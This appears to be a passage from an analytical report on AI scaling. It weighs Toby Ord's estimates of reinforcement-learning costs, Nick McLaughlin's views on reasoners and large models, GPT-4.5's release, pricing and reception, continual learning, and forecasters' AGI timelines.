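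In a second essay that month, Ord compared the two curves in OpenAI's o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the model from roughly 20 to 80 percent on AIME, while a hundredfold increase in RL took it only from about 33 to 66. Since the RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, the same gain needs

R = I²

where I is the multiple of inference compute and R the multiple of RL compute. Three times the thinking is worth about ten times the RL, and a hundred times the thinking is worth 10,000 times the RL.

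Ord then estimated how much RL would have to increase to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, for which OpenAI had increased pretraining about a hundredfold. He assumed that this was worth a thousandfold increase in inference, which he squared to get a millionfold increase in RL. Under Jones's rate from Hex, where ten times the training is worth fifteen times the search, the inference increase would be 225-fold and the RL increase about 50,000-fold. A company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining could not afford even the smaller RL increase.

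Scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, using ten times more of it raises the total cost by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord read a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI was spending as much on RL as on pretraining. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account, in which post-training and RL drove eighteen months of OpenAI's progress.

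His estimate rests mostly on competition mathematics and assumes that training methods stay about as efficient. It also leaves out some of what RL produces. Epoch AI points out that a reasoning model's successful chains of thought can be used to train later models, including ones that answer without long reasoning. The cost could be even higher for McLaughlin's tasks, because a judge has to read every attempt.

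### What McLaughlin has said since

In January 2025, McLaughlin announced on X that he was joining OpenAI. He described the job as "model design" and said he was excited to work on "agi character and capabilities", but didn't mention reasoners or transfer. In the later statements traced to him, he neither withdraws nor repeats the thesis of his November 2024 essay.

McLaughlin has said he is interested in scaling human feedback to the level of pretraining, which would address the gap he had described. This is consistent with his earlier view, because someone who believes that training on mathematics won't improve a model's essays has more reason to collect human judgements of essays.

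People can't do all that marking themselves. Plesner and colleagues estimate that their Gemma judge could grade 96,000 medical answers in about 14 hours on a single chip. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 8,000 hours, or about four working years, and reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining would require vastly more answers. McLaughlin's plan would therefore almost certainly need models that learn people's preferences and do most of the grading for them. Those models would have to learn to tell an expert's essay from a merely fluent one.

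## Model size, continual learning and when AGI arrives

In November 2023, McLaughlin expected OpenAI to release GPT-4.5, a larger successor to GPT-4, within about a month. A year later, in *The Problem with Reasoners*, he reported that this forecast had failed and said he was "unsure if we'll ever see GPT-4.5". OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, fourteen months after the date he first predicted and about three months after he expressed that doubt.

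McLaughlin based his first forecast on the scaling curves. He had thought a company could add parameters and data and "see predictably better results" unless the supply of text ran out. But the curves apply only to training runs that succeed and that somebody is willing to pay for. By 2024 he suspected that both conditions were hard to meet. Large runs are slow and expensive, so a company gets few attempts, and behind every model the public sees "there's a graveyard of failures". A large model also costs more to run for every customer, which is hard to justify when a smaller one gets similar benchmark scores.

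McLaughlin noticed that executives were talking differently too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, now spoke of "a new scaling direction", and people had almost stopped discussing GPT-5. McLaughlin wrote that this broke his heart, and he compared giant models to the Moon landings. His prediction that AI would stay at GPT-4's level in essay feedback and similar work applied only if nobody built larger models.

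### What happened with GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model yet. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025) that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted that scaling would stall, thought GPT-4.5 proved him right. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant the model to be GPT-5, but it never showed the expected improvement across the board.

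People arguing about GPT-4.5 often conflated three claims for which the evidence is very different: that the scaling laws had failed, that companies were no longer releasing larger models, and that larger models weren't worth their price.

There is little sign that the scaling laws failed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, a collection of reactions to the release, quotes Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI as saying that, among earlier models, ten times more training compute typically added about 10 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 20 points. Exam scores test the scaling laws only indirectly, because the laws are about prediction error, but these scores were not below the trend. GPT-4.5 also answered 62.5 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o and 47 percent for o1, as one would expect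 if larger models store more facts.

Marcus objected that the model still made things up, and it did give wrong answers to 37.1 percent of the SimpleQA questions. Its right and wrong answers add up to 99.6 percent, so it almost never declined to answer. That is a serious fault in a product, but a scaling law for prediction error does not imply that a larger model will decline questions it can't answer correctly.

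The long wait for a release was weak evidence that OpenAI had failed to build a larger model. Zvi reports speculation, which he finds plausible, that GPT-4.5 finished training in the summer of 2024 and that OpenAI held it back because chips were scarce and customers disliked high prices. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) notes that the model has the same training cut-off as GPT-4o, which is consistent with it being an older model. If the speculation is right, GPT-4.5 already existed when McLaughlin doubted that anyone would ever see it. Another user guessed that Anthropic had likewise kept a large model, Opus 3.5, inside the company to help build others. McLaughlin's point about running costs explains a finished but unreleased model better than his point about failed runs does.

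### Whether a larger model is worth its price

The complaint about price was much better founded. Willison lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. For example, a student might ask for feedback on a 4,000-token essay and get a 500-token reply. With o1, the bill would also include 1,000 reasoning tokens, the number McLaughlin found typical of its preview version, because OpenAI charges for those as output.

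| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | 1.5 cents |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | 15 cents |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | 37.5 cents |

Zvi told his readers to stop complaining, because even the highest of these prices is close to nothing for a person who will use the answer. That is true for the student, but a company that marks a million essays would pay $375,000 instead of $15,000 and would want to see a difference in the results. Sam Altman said OpenAI had run out of chips and could at first offer GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The company also wasn't sure it would keep selling access to developers. McLaughlin had been wrong about whether GPT-4.5 would appear, but largely right about why companies hesitated.

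Reasoning may eventually make large models look cheaper. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, points out that long chains of thought are expensive too, and that a larger model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. The longest chain McLaughlin had seen was roughly 10,000 tokens. If o1 thought for that long about the student's essay, its feedback would cost 69 cents, nearly twice as much as GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 would then be the cheaper choice, provided it doesn't need the extra thought.

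Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, observed that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, and concluded that pretraining was not the best way to use compute in 2025. He expected pretraining to become worthwhile again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over, though it says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing.

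### Whether AI stayed at GPT-4's level

GPT-4.5 did seem strongest where McLaughlin thought size mattered. Users praised its writing, taste and advice, and Zvi found a consensus that it had "big model smell", a phrase McLaughlin has claimed as his own. Human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 63 percent of professional questions, while the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 about 70 percent of the time. In early March, AI News (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 ranked first on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

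But the advantage was hard to see in short samples. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts and let readers vote, and they preferred GPT-4's answer on four of the five. Zvi, who liked GPT-4.5, agreed with the voters on all but one. Admirers replied that most people have no taste. That may be true, but a company can't easily charge fifteen times as much for a quality that most customers don't notice.

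One user's report counts more directly against McLaughlin's prediction. Eleanor Konik asked several models to outline a fifty-chapter book. GPT-4.5 fell short, while o1-pro, a version of o1 that thinks for longer, did well. Outlining is open-ended work with no answer key, and the reasoner beat the larger model at it. But this is only one task, and planning fifty chapters may suit a reasoner better than writing them.

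It is also unclear how much of GPT-4.5's charm came from its size. OpenAI had scaled up post-training as well and used new training techniques. At least one unimpressed user suspected that any magic people saw in the model came from reinforcement learning.

The condition in McLaughlin's prediction was never met, because a larger model did appear. But if SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI then built GPT-5 on the smaller GPT-4o, so the industry came fairly close to the situation he feared. Progress continued anyway, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained much of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computation, had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,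 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

tmychow puts GPT-4's pretraining at about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. On that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than four times as much compute as a model from early 2023. Training takes roughly

C = 6 · N · D

operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens of training text. If a developer increases N and D equally, four times the compute pays for a model only twice as large. Any compute that goes into reinforcement learning leaves less for size.

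McLaughlin described the industry's choice as one between better reasoners and larger models. Kaplan's account suggests a third option, getting more out of each operation. If researchers found ways every year to reach the same result with a third of the computation, then after three years a run of unchanged size would match one that originally needed 27 times as much. McLaughlin's remark about failed runs suggests why this approach might work better. The compute for one run of 10^27 operations is enough for a hundred runs of 10^25, and a laboratory that can make a hundred attempts will learn more about what works. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

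This largely refutes the claim that AI would "forever be stuck" without larger models. The experiments with rubrics and model judges described earlier also improved small models' fiction and chat without adding parameters. McLaughlin could answer that growth in general capability may come far more from gains in code and mathematics than in philosophy, and Kaplan's figures don't separate the two. He would then be defending the narrower claim that size helps most with the work that is hardest to measure, and GPT-4.5's admirers would agree.

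### How soon is "remarkably soon"?

McLaughlin is much vaguer about when AGI will arrive than he was in his forecast of GPT-4.5. In November 2024 he wrote that he expected transformative AI to "come remarkably soon", but none of his traceable statements gives a year or a probability. *AI Search* mentions 2030, but only as the date of an imagined supercluster.

The optimism fits poorly with the rest of the November essay. The longest o1 chains he had seen matched a few hours of human writing, and he thought superintelligence would need AI that could "think for centuries of human time". If 10,000 tokens correspond to three hours, a century of 2,000-hour working years is about 670 million tokens, or 67,000 times as many. He also doubted that reasoners could do such thinking outside mathematics and code. So his "remarkably soon" must have depended on something other than reasoners as they then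 were. He hoped that laboratories would "iron out the wrinkles in scaling model size".

In his later statements, McLaughlin changed the method he expected to lead to AGI but not the date. In January 2025 he took a job at OpenAI working on AGI's character, which suggests he thought AGI was close enough to need designing. By June 2026 his page stressed human feedback and didn't mention larger models. Over two years he had publicly placed his hopes in longer thinking, then in larger models, and then in feedback. His change of job explains some of that, and the three approaches are compatible.

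Other forecasters did revise their dates because of GPT-4.5. Eli Lifland wrote that he was lengthening his timelines because the model cost far more than GPT-4o and was not much better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said his median had slipped to 2028, mostly for other reasons but partly because pretraining seemed to have slowed. Zvi quotes dozens of people on the release, but not McLaughlin, who by then worked at OpenAI, the model's developer.

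### Models that keep learning

By mid-2025, many people debating when AGI would arrive had shifted their focus from model size to continual learning. McLaughlin has said very little publicly about continual learning. He came closest in *Search vs Training*, where he briefly mentioned a system that keeps learning from its own answers. This section therefore compares his position with those of others, whose discussions he did not join.

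Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that continual learning is the main obstacle to AGI (Patel, 2025). He had tried using language models for his own editing and found that they were decent at first but never got better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028, and that it could learn a job as well as a person does by 2032.

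Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* collects several replies to Patel's essay. Kokotajlo agreed with most of it but gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up AI research, so that an invention that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within the same year. The two disagreed mostly about whether AI would help invent continual learning.

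Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Patel was wrong to see a difference in kind between human learning and reinforcement learning. He argued that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same. He thought models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each case, but are improving at both. Unreliable judgment is also the problem McLaughlin had described with grading essays, and it remains whether a model learns before or after release.

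Kokotajlo also described a partial solution, in which a company retrains its model every week, and later every day, on what it has done at work. This is close to McLaughlin's stated interest in using much more human feedback. If people's corrections were added to training fast enough, the accountant's assistant from the start of this report might still fail to apply her rule on Tuesday but apply it by the following week. McLaughlin hasn't described his work this way, and retraining would be an expensive way to teach a model how one firm treats refunds.

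Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which describes the large sums paid to doctors and other experts for writing questions, answers and examples of reasoning. It likens the result to the expert systems of an earlier era, whose builders wrote specialists' knowledge directly into programs. On this view, the need for so much hand-made material is a sign that the models still lack the core ability to learn. McLaughlin's programme of human feedback on the scale of pretraining could then be the way to teach judgement, or a very costly substitute for a model that learns by itself. A fair test would be whether models need less feedback for each new profession than for the last.

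Jerry Tworek, who led the development of o1 and o3 at OpenAI before leaving, worked on the approach McLaughlin had criticised and came to a harsher conclusion about it. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of a January interview, says he believes the current approach has a ceiling because its models are brilliant at what they have trained for but can't get themselves unstuck. McLaughlin's complaint in 2024 was about which subjects reinforcement learning could teach. Tworek's objection would apply even if it could teach all of them, and would also apply to a larger model that stopped learning when it was released.

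Leaders of AI companies disagree as well. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the gap is major, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence to the contrary.

Patel has since shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, the clearest example of a field where answers are easy to verify. McLaughlin's 2024 argument would have discouraged that inference, since he thought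 skill in mathematics didn't transfer to other fields. But Patel's forecast could hold without such transfer if AI research is enough like mathematics for models to master it. Those models could then work on the remaining fields, much as Kokotajlo had argued against Patel the year before.

The researcher Ege Erdil was still far from convinced. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation also requires building robots and reorganising firms, so Erdil's 2040 and Patel's 2030 are partly dates for different events. Erdil's 20 percent estimate, however, concerns nearly the same event as Patel's 2030 date, and there the two do disagree. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already spoken of an "AGI era"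 in September 2026.
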